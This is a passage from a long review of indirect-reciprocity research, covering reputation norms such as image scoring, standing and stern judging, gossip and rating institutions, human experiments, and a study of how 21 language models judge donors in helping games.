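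This seems to contradict the gossip model, in which a positive bias helps, but the harm done by an undeserved bad label depends on whether people can choose their partners. A group that wrongly turns Ben away loses little if it can replace him with another cooperator. In the donation game, Carla can't pick someone else. If she refuses to help Ben because of a false rumour, anyone who still thinks well of him will think worse of her, and the disagreement spreads. False praise is therefore more dangerous than false blame when people can choose their partners, and less dangerous when they can't.

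The mistakes in these simulations were random. Giardini and Vilone left out malicious gossip, partly because an earlier study had found it in less than 5% of everyday conversations.

### Public ratings

A community can also appoint someone to do the judging. Radzvilavicius and colleagues proposed an institution that monitors behaviour and broadcasts everyone's reputation. It resembles the single source in the gossip model, but it can collect many reports, while that source is an ordinary member who has seen one act by each person.

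The equivalence between τ and Q suggests how much people must rely on the institution. In the running example, stern judging becomes stable once people take about a third of their opinions from the institution, but they have to take about 80% from it for 90% of labels to be good.

Getting observers to agree helps more than making their judgments more accurate. If everyone follows one rater who is wrong 2% of the time, as often as they are, the share of people judged good rises from 0.50 to 0.96. If an institution instead asks three such raters independently and broadcasts the majority verdict, the error rate falls to about 0.1%, but the share judged good rises only to 0.98, even if everyone follows the verdict. Private mistakes do more harm than shared ones because, besides misjudging one person, they can lead observers to disagree and think badly of each other.

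People also have some reason to follow such an institution once others do. A stern judge approves of discriminators who share the judge's opinion of the recipient, so a donor who looks up the official label will please every observer who has looked it up too. A donor gains nothing by looking up the label if nobody else does. An institution might therefore have trouble getting started even where people would be glad to follow it later.

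Someone also has to pay for a shared source of ratings, which raises the free-rider problem that Sasaki and colleagues described. Because everyone relies on the same source, a single false rating can deprive someone of help from the whole community, whereas a rumour would have to pass through many people to have that effect.

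## Generous, graded and abstaining rules

Gossip and public ratings reduce disagreement by getting people to share their opinions. Theorists have also tried changing the reputation rules so that people who never share opinions disagree less often, or so that their disagreements do less harm.

### Forgiving at random

Forgiveness works well in direct reciprocity. If one of two tit-for-tat players fails to help by mistake, the other retaliates, and from then on they take turns refusing. Generous tit for tat ends this by forgiving some refusals. With b = 5 and c = 1, it can forgive up to 80% of them (1 − c/b) before a partner does better by always refusing.

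In 2021, Schmid and colleagues tested whether generosity also helps the leading eight sustain cooperation when labels are private. They distinguished two kinds. Under *assessment generosity*, an observer who should assign a bad label sometimes assigns a good one. Under *action generosity*, a donor who should refuse sometimes helps anyway.

In one set of simulations, a third of the players followed standing (L1), a third always helped and a third always refused. Observers misperceived 5% of acts, in either direction. The table shows how 5% generosity of each kind affected the followers' opinions.

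| Generosity | Followers who look bad to other followers | Refusers who look good to followers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Assessment | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Action | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Assessment generosity made both figures worse because it happens in private. Suppose Eva never helps anyone, and Carla forgives her without telling anyone. Carla then wastes help on Eva and thinks less of Dan for refusing Eva, though he couldn't have known Carla had forgiven her. If Carla instead helps Eva while still thinking badly of her, everyone can see the help, and it creates no hidden disagreement.

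Neither kind of generosity helped much once strategies could evolve. With standing, refusers made up 66% of the population on average without generosity, 67% with action generosity and 79% with assessment generosity. Only Staying (L7) gained. Action generosity raised its share from 24% to 27%, and the best rate was about 8%, but most players still refused. Consistent standing (L2), the most successful norm, did best without generosity.

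Schmid and colleagues explain the contrast with tit for tat by arguing that a generous donor gives up c and may also lose a good label for helping someone whom others think is bad. In direct reciprocity the only judge is the partner, who welcomes the help. But this can't be the whole explanation, because helping never earns a bad label under standing and simple standing, and generosity didn't rescue those rules either. The simulations suggest that generous players also find it harder to displace refusers because they help them.

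### Scores instead of labels

Two years later, Schmid and colleagues kept the same norms but replaced the two private labels with a whole-number score. An observer adds 1 to a donor's score after an act that is good under the norm and subtracts 1 after a bad one, within limits such as −5 and +5. Anyone with a score of 0 or more counts as good.

Suppose Carla gives Ben a score of +3. He helps Anna, but Carla thinks he refused and lowers his score to +2. She still considers him good, so she helps him and agrees with everyone else about how to treat him. If she used only two labels, good and bad, the same mistake would have led her to label him bad.

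The protection grows quickly with the length of the scale. Suppose Ben always helps good people and Carla misperceives 5% of his acts. If she uses only two labels, good and bad, he looks bad to her 5% of the time. With scores of −1, 0 and +1, this falls to about 0.3%. On a scale from −5 to +5, Ben usually has the top score, and Carla's mistakes would have to outnumber her correct observations by six to bring him down to −1. On this scale, he looks bad to her about once in 47 million observations.

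When reputations were scores instead of two labels, all of the leading eight rules were at least as likely to recover from a single disagreement. In large populations, everyone agreed again before anybody refused help because of the mistake.

Only four of the norms also succeeded when they competed with unconditional helpers and refusers. Standing, consistent standing and staying were each common more than 80% of the time when observers misperceived 5% of acts and b/c = 5, and judging (L8) was common almost 70% of the time. When observers misperceived 10% of acts, donors still helped in about 85% of interactions under the first three norms. Under judging, the rate stayed above 50%, well below the 75% given for all four norms in the paper's introduction.

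Simple standing, stern judging, L4 and L5 still failed, because they approve when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient. Schmid and colleagues call such norms gullible. Suppose two thirds of the population are helpers in good standing and the rest always refuse. Under simple standing, without errors, a refuser looks good a quarter of the time with two labels but only about 2.5% of the time with scores from −5 to +5, because most refusals are to good recipients and lower the refuser's score by a point. But when everyone refuses, players gain points about as often as they lose them, so about half look good however long the scale is. A few newcomers who follow the norm then waste their help on these refusers.

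When labels are private, the four principles behind the leading eight need a fifth, which is that a bad donor must not become good by refusing a bad recipient. This excludes both of the second-order rules that work so well when labels are public.

Cooperation was highest on scales of intermediate length. On a longer scale, someone who has reached +5 can refuse six good people before looking bad, and discriminators keep helping them until then. Consistent standing did worse with three scores than with two labels, falling from 89% of the time to 46%, but it recovered on longer scales. Moving the threshold made little difference unless it came close to either end of the scale.

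In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) let both reputations and the amount of help vary continuously. The stability of cooperation in their model depends heavily on how people judge a well-regarded donor who helps someone with a poor reputation. Stern judging and simple standing also differ in how they judge this act.

Observers can also get the benefit of a score by looking at several acts before they decide. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, found that pooling observations restores agreement if people tolerate some bad acts. Suppose stern judges with independent opinions look at two acts by each donor and call the donor bad only if both look bad. In the running example, the share considered good rises from 0.50 to more than 0.99.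 The tolerance makes opinions more favourable, and observers rarely disagree once nearly everyone looks good to nearly everyone. Refusers are still considered good only about 4% of the time, because both of their acts usually look bad.

### Three labels and image scoring

In 2013, Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda searched through rules with three reputation labels instead of two and found that image scoring can support cooperation under mild conditions, even when reputations are public.

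A simple version shows how. Call the labels bad, neutral and good. Helping moves a donor up one step, refusing moves the donor down one, and discriminators refuse only recipients labelled bad. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes neutral and still gets help, so the chain of refusals stops there. If a donor moves up with probability y at each turn, the time spent at the three labels is proportional to (1 − y)², y(1 − y) and y². The donor is therefore neutral or good for a share

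y / (1 − y + y²)

of the time. In the running example this comes to 99.8%, whereas with two labels only 34% of players are good.

The third label also weakens Leimar and Hammerstein's objection that donors should help either everyone or no one. Each additional act of help now benefits the donor less, because a player with the top label can't rise further. Discriminators earn slightly more than unconditional helpers, by about 0.001 over one turn as donor and one as recipient.

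Strict donors, who help only good recipients and refuse neutral ones, earn even more while they are rare. If all donors were strict, bad labels would pile up again and help would almost disappear. But a neutral label loses its value as strict donors spread, which favours lenient donors. In the running example, the two types earn the same when about 8% of donors are strict, and help remains common. The payoff differences are so small that chance could easily outweigh them in a small population.

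### Declining to judge

Observers who aren't sure how to judge a donor's treatment of a bad person could abstain from judging it. Under the *staying* rule, an observer applies image scoring when the recipient is good and leaves the donor's label unchanged when the recipient is bad. Sasaki and colleagues point out that this produces the same labels as L7 but takes less effort, because the observer can ignore the act once they know the recipient is bad.

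They compared the rules with public labels by asking how many discriminators it takes to displace a population of refusers. Write λ for (1 − ε)(1 − 2μ), the amount by which trying to help a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good label. Discriminators spread if their share of the population exceeds

μc / [(b − c)λ] under staying, and c / (bλ) under simple standing or stern judging.

With the error rates of the running example, the conditions are as follows.

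| Rule | b/c needed for discriminators to be stable | Share needed to displace refusers, b/c = 5 | The same, b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 1.02 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Simple standing | 1.06 | 21% | 53% |
| Stern judging | 1.06 | 21% | 53% |

Simple standing and stern judging need so many discriminators because refusers earn good labels by refusing to help each other. Under staying, refusers who meet bad recipients keep their current label. They become good only when an observer makes an assessment error after they refuse to help someone good.

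The figure of 0.5% assumes that labels have time to settle. With so few discriminators, only about 2.5% of the population is good, so observers judge a donor in one turn out of forty. A small group of discriminators could die out by chance long before others learned to recognize them.

Abstaining doesn't resolve private disagreement by itself, so staying does very poorly when opinions are independent. It has to be combined with something like scores, which protect its followers from their occasional mistakes.

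### Taking the donor's view

Much of the damage under stern judging comes from observers who condemn donors for acting on a different opinion of the recipient. In *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) asked what would happen if observers judged donors by the donors' own opinions of the recipient. They call this empathy, meaning taking another person's perspective, and write E for the probability that an observer does it.

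Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is bad. Dan agrees with her about Ben, but Carla thinks he is good. Under ordinary stern judging, Dan would therefore judge Anna good and Carla would judge her bad. If they instead ask whether Anna acted correctly given her own opinion of Ben, both approve. Their disagreement about Ben no longer affects what they think of anyone who deals with him.

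In the model each observer judges a different act, so opinions would otherwise be independent. For discriminators under stern judging, the share good settles where

g = E [0.9608g + 0.98(1 − g)] + (1 − E) [0.9608g² + 0.0592g(1 − g) + 0.98(1 − g)²]

in the running example. The first bracket is the equation for public labels, because an observer who takes the donor's view can't disagree with the donor about the recipient. The second contains the cases where they do disagree. The share good is 0.50 at E = 0, 0.61 at 0.2, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.96 at 1. Discriminators can resist refusers once E is above about 0.11, which has the same effect as consulting a single source of gossip a third of the time.

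In simulations of 100 players with random changes of strategy, stern judging produced the most help when empathy (E) was high, followed by simple standing and image scoring, but image scoring produced the most when E was close to zero, since it needs no empathy.

This is difficult because an observer has to know what the donor privately thinks. Carla can't infer this from the refusal itself. If she assumed that anyone who refuses must think badly of the recipient, she would excuse every refusal, including those of people who never help. In the model, observers know when a donor has refused someone the donor considers good, and they condemn the refusal. Real donors who refuse have good reason to claim they thought the recipient was a cheat, so observers would need independent evidence, such as what the donor had said about the recipient beforehand.

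Radzvilavicius and colleagues also let empathy evolve, with players copying the empathy level of those who earned more. Stern judging is the rule that depends most on empathy. Under it, in a population of discriminators with b/c = 5, E settles at about three quarters if it starts above roughly a quarter. If it starts lower, it declines to zero and refusers take over. Under simple standing, empathy eventually disappears if strategies can change too, because unconditional helpers mix with the discriminators and the level of empathy that selection favours keeps falling.

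### Judging the recipient too

All the rules so far leave the recipient's label unchanged. But onlookers may sympathize with someone who is refused help, or suspect that the person deserved it. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) examined norms that update both players' labels after each act. They found that 2,944 of more than a million such norms are stable and fully cooperative when labels are public and errors are rare.

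Some of these rules speed up recovery by treating a refusal as a punishment served. Suppose Anna is labelled bad by mistake. Under the leading eight, she can clear her name the next time she is a donor, and she is refused once on average before then. If being refused also makes her good again, her next turn in either role ends the label. Half the time she is the donor on that turn and loses nothing, so a mistaken label leads to only half a refusal on average.

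Forgiving people sooner also reduces the penalty for cheating. A cheat saves c and now expects to lose only b/2, so the norm is stable only if b/c is above 2 instead of 1. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) describes the choice as between forgiving norms, which restore a punished player's label, and unforgiving ones, which require the player to make amends first.

Updating the recipient's reputation also lets norms work without justified refusals. In one group of stable norms, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad, and the recipient becomes good. The bad label passes from one player to the other, so it doesn't multiply as it does under image scoring, and whoever holds it can lose it by helping someone good. These norms also require b/c above 2.

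When opinions are private, observers have a different reason to update their view of the recipient, because the way a donor treats someone reveals what the donor thinks of them. Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues studied this in *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, a PNAS paper announced by Kobe University (2026). Under their most effective rule for recipients, *recipient image scoring*, observers judge people good if they receive help and bad if they don't. If Carla and Dan disagree about Ben and then see Anna help him, both now think he is good, even though they never discussed him.

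The effect on stern judging can be large. Suppose everyone sees every act, stern judges also apply recipient image scoring, and observers make assessment errors about the recipient 2% of the time too. A player's latest turn was equally likely to be as donor or as recipient. Disagreement carries over from the recipient to the donor as before, but two observers disagree about the recipient only if exactly one of them has just made an error, which has probability 0.0392. Disagreement then settles where

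d = ½ [0.9608d + 0.0392(1 − d)] + ½ × 0.0392,

which gives d = 0.07 instead of 0.50. The share good rises from 0.50 to about 0.86. Discriminators earn 3.39, compared with 2.98 for someone who always helps and 0.79 for someone who always refuses, so they resist both.

Tham's team used the Fugaku supercomputer to test more than a million combinations of rules. They found 61 norms that were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative, and all 61 updated the recipient's label in some way. They don't think this makes gossip or public institutions unnecessary, and suggest that the different mechanisms may have evolved together.

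Recipient image scoring gives a bad label to a person who has been refused help, whereas the forgiving norms clear that person's record. When labels are public, observers learn nothing new about the recipient from a refusal, so they can forgive. When labels are private, they learn what the donor thinks of the recipient, and adopting that opinion brings them into agreement, whether or not it is fair. If Anna can't give Ben a lift because her car won't start, Ben gets a bad label. Other people then refuse him too, and each refusal confirms the label until his next turn as donor. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying, and says that whether people judge each other this way remains to be tested.

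## Which rules people follow

The four main rules differ only in how they judge donors who meet bad recipients. Experiments on which rule people follow therefore have to test whether people excuse someone who refused to help a known cheat, and whether they condemn someone who helped one. Image scorers would do neither, people who follow simple standing would excuse the refusal but not condemn the help, and stern judges would do both.

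### Why the first experiments fit both scoring and standing

In an influential 2000 experiment, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested whether people reward those who have helped others. According to Milinski, eight groups of ten Swiss students played six rounds under pseudonyms, and each student was donor once and recipient once per round. Donors saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions before deciding whether to give money. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher average image scores than those who got nothing.

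The finding that people help those who help others has replicated well. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) reports a replication with six groups of ten players. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 above their group's average, and those who got nothing had scores 0.46 below it. This is a large effect by the usual convention (partial η² = 0.16), although the comparison had to leave out the eight players who always gave and the three who never did. Nine earlier experiments of the same general design had also found this pattern.

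None of this distinguishes scoring from standing. A donor who sees only that a recipient has refused three times can't tell whether the refusals were justified. People who often refuse to help have low image scores, and most have probably lost their good standing too, so a donor would turn them away under either rule.

### The student who always refused

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to tell the two rules apart. They formed 23 groups of seven and secretly instructed one member of each group to refuse help every time. Image scorers and followers of standing should both refuse to help that player, so the researchers looked at how the group then treated those who had refused that player.

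Over 16 rounds, other players refused these people almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The result counts equally against stern judging, which also excuses these people's own refusals.

The participants also seemed to expect this treatment. Those who had refused the constant refuser were more generous to everyone else, as if to make up for it. They would have had no reason to do this if they had expected the others to excuse them.

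In 12 of the groups, the screen showed donors how the recipient had acted and whom the recipient had been dealing with. In the other 11, it showed only how the recipient had acted. The extra information made no obvious difference, but Milinski points out that everyone had watched all the earlier interactions anyway, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether people want such information. The stronger evidence is that people penalized justified refusals they had seen for themselves.

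### Whether memory is the obstacle

Milinski and colleagues suggest that standing may demand too much working memory. Milinski later added that people may have come to prefer scoring because standing failed too often when information was missing.

An experiment on distraction shows that such games easily overload people. In *Exposure to superfluous information reduces cooperation and increases antisocial punishment*, dos Santos, Braithwaite and Wedekind (2014) had 74 students in Edinburgh play 24 rounds in eight groups. An arrow on a shared screen showed each player's image score, so nobody had to remember anything. In three of the groups, the experimenters also said a few needless words before each decision, such as "Donor number 7, please make your choice."

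The distracted groups helped less than the quiet ones. They still favoured recipients with high scores, but they paid less attention to their own scores. In the quiet groups, donors with very low scores often helped even recipients with low scores, apparently to repair their own reputations. Generous players in the quiet groups received enough help over the whole game to make up for what they had given, but those in the distracted groups did not.

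If a few spoken words can disrupt a game this simple, people may well find it too hard to keep track of which refusals were justified. But dos Santos and colleagues did not test whether people judge justified refusals differently, and only three groups heard the distracting words.

Memory also can't easily explain everything in the 2001 experiment. A player who never helps has the easiest bad reputation to remember, and 12 of the groups penalized justified refusals too, even though they had the context on their screens.

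### When people can look up the context

Other experiments have found that people do consider whom a donor helped or refused. Tateishi and Imada (2026) review several of them in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*.

In 2005 Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels compared donors who knew nothing about the recipient, donors who knew what the recipient had last done, and donors who also knew how the recipient's own recipient had behaved. Donors helped most when they had all this information. They were more likely to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one. Like stern judges, they were also more likely to help someone who had helped a good recipient than someone who had helped a bad one. Milinski cites the experiment's results as similar to his own, but by Tateishi and Imada's account they support the opposite conclusion.

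In an experiment by Aljaž Ule and colleagues (2009), donors could help, do nothing or punish, and could pay a small fee to find out whom the recipient had dealt with. Among donors who helped selectively, some used this information, but about twice as many relied only on what the recipient had done. Violet Swakman and colleagues (2016) also charged for this information and found that people used it mainly to judge refusals. People were more willing to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one.

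Isamu Okada and colleagues (2018) found the same asymmetry. Most participants looked at both kinds of information, but they helped anyone who had helped before, regardless of who had received that help.

This pattern is closer to simple standing than to stern judging, because a stern judge would have to check whom a donor had helped as well as whom they had refused.

Rie Mashima and Nobuyuki Takahashi (2008) found some evidence of stern judging when they asked people to rate donors in written scenarios. People rated helping a bad recipient as more generous than helping a good one but less socially appropriate, and they were less willing to help a donor who had done it. It is hard to say whether people condemn helping a cheat, perhaps because they can admire the kindness and still think it was wrong.

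### Justified refusal as a neutral act

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, studied how people judge all four combinations of act and recipient. They ran three online experiments in Japan, each with 200 different people.

In one scenario, Alice asks her colleague Bob to take over her night shift at a restaurant. Alice is either a hard worker who always covers for others or someone who often skips shifts for selfish reasons, and Bob either agrees or refuses. In a second, a neighbour asks for personal advice. The third is a giving game in which the recipient had given in either all or none of the last five rounds.

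Participants rated how reliable the donor was, how much they liked the donor and how sympathetic they felt. The three ratings add up to a score between 3 and 15, with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median scores.

| Scenario | Helped a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient | Refused a good recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 13 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Personal advice | 13 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
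| Giving game | 11 | 11 | 9 | 8 |

The median rating for a justified refusal was exactly neutral in all three scenarios. The ratings formed a single peak in the middle, rather than the two peaks expected if people were split between image scorers, who disapprove of such refusals, and followers of standing, who approve. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that most people withhold judgment.

Stern judging is a poor match for how people rated donors. People rated donors who helped a bad recipient almost as highly as those who helped a good one, and clearly higher than those who refused to help a bad one.

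The neutral rating's effect on cooperation depends on whether it changes the donor's earlier reputation. If people leave that reputation as it was, the rule matches standing (L1), one of the leading eight. It doesn't match staying, because the participants gave donors credit for helping a bad recipient. If people instead move the donor's reputation towards the middle, donors with good reputations damage them by refusing to help cheats, as they do under image scoring. The experiments don't show which of these people do, because the participants knew nothing about the donor's past. Yamamoto and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a neutral answer meant "I don't know" or "I'd rather not judge".

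### Inside and outside the group

Tateishi and Imada suspected that people make the effort to consider context only when judging their own group, where reputations matter most to them. They recruited 604 people in Japan and divided them into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 donors in a giving game on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Donors and recipients could belong to either group, and each recipient had given in either all or none of the last five rounds.

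Participants in both groups took the recipient's reputation into account. They rated donors who had refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who had refused a bad one, and donors who had helped a good recipient about 4 points higher than donors who had helped a bad one.

Image scorers would have shown neither difference, and followers of simple standing would have shown only the one between refusals. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient is as bad as refusing a good one, so the two differences should have been about equal. The 4-point difference is in the direction stern judging predicts, but participants still generally rated people who helped a bad recipient as good.

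The painting groups made a clear difference to ratings of donors who helped, but not to ratings of donors who refused. The recipient's reputation changed a helper's rating by 6 points more when the donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both were outsiders (95% credible interval 3.3 to 8.8). People may therefore come slightly closer to stern judging when they judge their own group. These groups had no shared history, though, so the result may not hold for real groups.

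Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would give money to each donor. Participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, which contradicts their own ratings and all four rules. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, but they suggest that people might dislike recipients who seem too generous. They recommend repeating the test with real money, and until someone does, it is risky to assume that people help those they rate highly.

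### Image scorers or readers of context

The evidence for image scoring comes mainly from experiments in which people play for money. Participants in the 2001 experiment penalized justified refusals, and most selective helpers in Ule's experiment did not use the context. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, found something similar among 160 people in Budapest. Participants played Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners and privately scored the 19 others in their session from 0 to 100. Cooperating raised a player's score by about 12 points, and the new score also depended strongly on the previous one. The reputation of the player's opponent had little effect, so people judged a refusal much the same whether or not the opponent deserved it.

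The evidence that people use context comes from experiments that made it easy to use. In the two Japanese studies, participants saw one donor and one recipient at a time, and the recipient had either a spotless record or a terrible one. Tateishi and Imada also had participants confirm how the recipient had behaved before rating the donor, which drew attention to that behavior. In Budapest, by contrast, participants had to keep track of 19 people they knew only by number.

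The results also conflict less than they seem to. A neutral rating is still worse than the rating for helping. If donors help only people they think well of, someone who has refused a cheat will get less help than someone who has helped everyone, even though nobody thinks the refusal was wrong. This could look like image scoring in the giving game in the table, where a justified refusal scored 9, two points below helping and only one point above an unjustified refusal. In the two everyday scenarios, a justified refusal scored three points above an unjustified one. An experiment that records only whether people help could easily miss a one-point difference.

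People therefore probably look first at whether someone helped, and consider the context when the person refused and the context is easy to see. The 12 groups in 2001 are still hard to explain this way, because they penalized justified refusals with the context on the screen. Tateishi and Imada note that those participants had more to process because they were playing the game as well as rating others. They propose varying the mental load directly, which would be a better test than comparing experiments that differ in many other ways.

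On either reading, few people seem to be stern judges. Most would probably think well of Carla for taking in a cheat whose house had flooded. People like Dan, who help everyone, would then keep their good reputations, and cooperation would lack stern judging's protection against them.

### What people do with gossip

In most of these experiments, participants could see what others had done. In *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, Sommerfeld (2008) describes an experiment, first published with three colleagues in 2007, that tested how well gossip can replace direct observation. 126 biology students in Germany and Austria played in 14 groups of nine. Helping cost the donor €1.25 and gave the recipient €2. In some rounds donors saw the recipient's past decisions, and in others they saw only a comment of up to 50 characters by another student who had seen those decisions.

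Participants gossiped honestly, writing more positive comments about people who had helped more often, and donors helped more often when the comment was positive. But much of the information was lost. According to the lines Sommerfeld fitted to the data, donors who saw all six decisions helped about 27% of the people who had never helped and 79% of those who always had. When donors read only gossip about the same people, the figures were about 48% and 60%, and the remaining trend was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the comments were ambiguous. The writer's intended positivity explained only about 10% of the variation in how positive the reader found a comment.

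Gossip influenced donors even when they could already see what the recipient had done. In two rounds, the experimenters showed donors the recipient's six real decisions along with an invented comment, such as "nasty miser" or "generous player!" They told donors that the comment was about those same decisions, so it couldn't contain anything new. Donors helped 62% of the time without a comment, 75% with a positive one and 50% with a negative one.

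Sommerfeld thinks people are used to relying on what others say, because in daily life they hear about far more than they see. Another possibility is that a comment shows what other people think of the recipient. A donor who follows standing or stern judging and cares about their own reputation should want to know this, since observers who think well of the recipient will disapprove of a refusal. But the experiment doesn't directly support either rule, because participants never learned whether a refusal was justified.

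When donors read gossip along with a comment about its writer, praise or criticism of the writer did not change how often they helped. In a follow-up with eleven groups of twelve, Sommerfeld found that reading several comments about the same person made it easier for donors to direct help to those who had helped others.

Gossip does not always raise cooperation. In the Budapest experiment, participants played five rounds without gossip and could then send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players. Cooperation rose significantly in only one of four versions, from 21% to 33%, and then fell back. In that version, participants had a limited number of reputation points to hand out and earned money for the points they received. Their messages mostly matched what they had seen, but competing for points made them more negative about players with high scores.

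People seem to be fairly honest when they have nothing to gain from lying. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, review several experiments with trust games, in which one player sends money to another who can return some of it. In one, by Dietmar Fehr and Matthias Sutter, 75% of messages were true, 7% were false and the rest were unclear. Miguel Fonseca and Kim Peters found that cooperation fell when the experimenters distorted the gossip but rose when participants distorted it themselves. Most of these participants had exaggerated to punish cheats or help the listener. Participants lied twice as often when Peters and Fonseca made them compete with each other.

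Testori and colleagues then used a computer simulation to study selfish gossip, which people had little reason to spread in these experiments. Some simulated players reported truthfully whether their last partner had cooperated. Others always said that the partner had not, to look better by comparison. A third type vented their feelings by complaining about bad partners, and never mentioned good ones.

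When players were matched at random and started out cooperating half the time, truthful gossip led to no more cooperation than personal experience alone, and both selfish gossip and venting led to less. Truthful gossip could raise cooperation in some other conditions, depending on how cooperative the players were at the start. The simulated players believed everything they heard from anyone. This is a simplification, but Sommerfeld's students also ignored what they read about the gossipers.

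## Which rules language models and learning agents follow

People increasingly ask language models for advice about other people, and programs built on these models have begun to interact with each other directly. Researchers have asked models to judge donors, had them gossip in helping games, and trained simpler agents to maintain their own reputations.

### Asking 21 models for a verdict

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 language models on the four combinations of act and recipient. Each prompt introduced two people, stated that the model had earlier thought the recipient good or bad, and described the donor helping or not helping. The model had to answer "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five wordings, 16 names from four regions of the world and several situations, such as a request for money to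 buy food, to produce 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 per combination.

The table shows how often some of the models called the donor good. The last column, calculated from these figures and the error rates of the running example, shows how much trying to help a bad recipient raises a donor's chance of a good label.

| Model | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient | Rise from helping the bad |
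|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 25% | 97% | 73% | 0.22 |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% | 0.14 |
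| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | −0.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | 0.16 |

The models mostly gave similar ratings to donors who met good recipients, except for Llama 2 7B, which rated nearly everyone good. Their ratings differed for donors who met bad recipients, which is also where the theoretical rules differ. Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Phi-3.5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were close to image scoring, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated about 70% of refusals to help bad recipients as good. Gemma 2 27B mixed image scoring with shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Within most model families, newer and larger models were further from image scoring and closer to simple standing.

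A rule that is close to a stable one does not necessarily make discriminators stable. Glynatsi and colleagues' condition requires that, with b/c = 5, trying to help raises the chance of a good label by more than 0.2 when the recipient is good and by less than 0.2 when the recipient is bad. Of the 21 models, only DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B meet both requirements. Grok 2 narrowly fails the second. GPT-4o's judgments resemble simple standing, but it labels almost a third of justified refusals bad, so donors would do better to help everyone.

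This calculation treats each percentage as the chance of a verdict, but much of the variation came from the prompts. When a prompt named a concrete kind of help and spelled out its cost and benefit, the models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient than when the prompt was vague. Using names that suggested a different gender or region had a smaller effect, shifting the verdicts by up to about 10% when averaged over all models. Women who refused men got more lenient verdicts than men who refused women.

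Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to label the donor "good" or "bad", mostly when the donor had refused to help or when the prompt was vague about costs. Pires and colleagues excluded these answers, so the percentages for those two models describe only the cases they judged. People in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments rated justified refusals as neutral, but a test that allows only "good" or "bad" can't show whether language models would do the same.

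### A population that takes the advice

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who all adopt the judgments of one language model. Each person always helps, always refuses or discriminates, and tends to copy those who earn more. With b/c = 5 and implementation and assessment errors each occurring 1% of the time, donors helped in about 96% of interactions under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. These are long-run averages over a population that keeps changing strategies, so cooperation is fairly common under image scoring even though discriminators aren't stable under it.

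Those figures assume public reputations. When people's opinions were private and independent, only verdicts close to image scoring sustained any cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B had the best verdicts for public reputations, but they led to almost no cooperation in the private case. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts sustained about the same moderate level of cooperation in both cases.

People who consult the same language model can still disagree about Anna, because in these prompts the verdict on her depends on what the user already thinks of Ben. If Carla tells the model that Ben is good and Dan tells it that he is bad, a model that follows stern judging will give them opposite verdicts on Anna, just as their own judgment would. A service that stored one label for Ben would avoid this disagreement.

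The simulation covers implementation errors, assessment errors and private disagreement. It leaves out misperceived acts and false reports, and it assumes that people follow the model's advice. All 21 models date from before mid-2025, so the table is a poor guide to the advice people would get today.

### Instructions that backfire

Pires and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompts for four of the models. In one version, they told the models that the verdict could affect other people's willingness to help, and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. This moved the models towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%. By the condition above, the instruction was worse for cooperation when reputations are public, because helping a bad recipient now raises the donor's chance of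 a good label by 0.40. It might help when reputations are private, since image scoring does best there.

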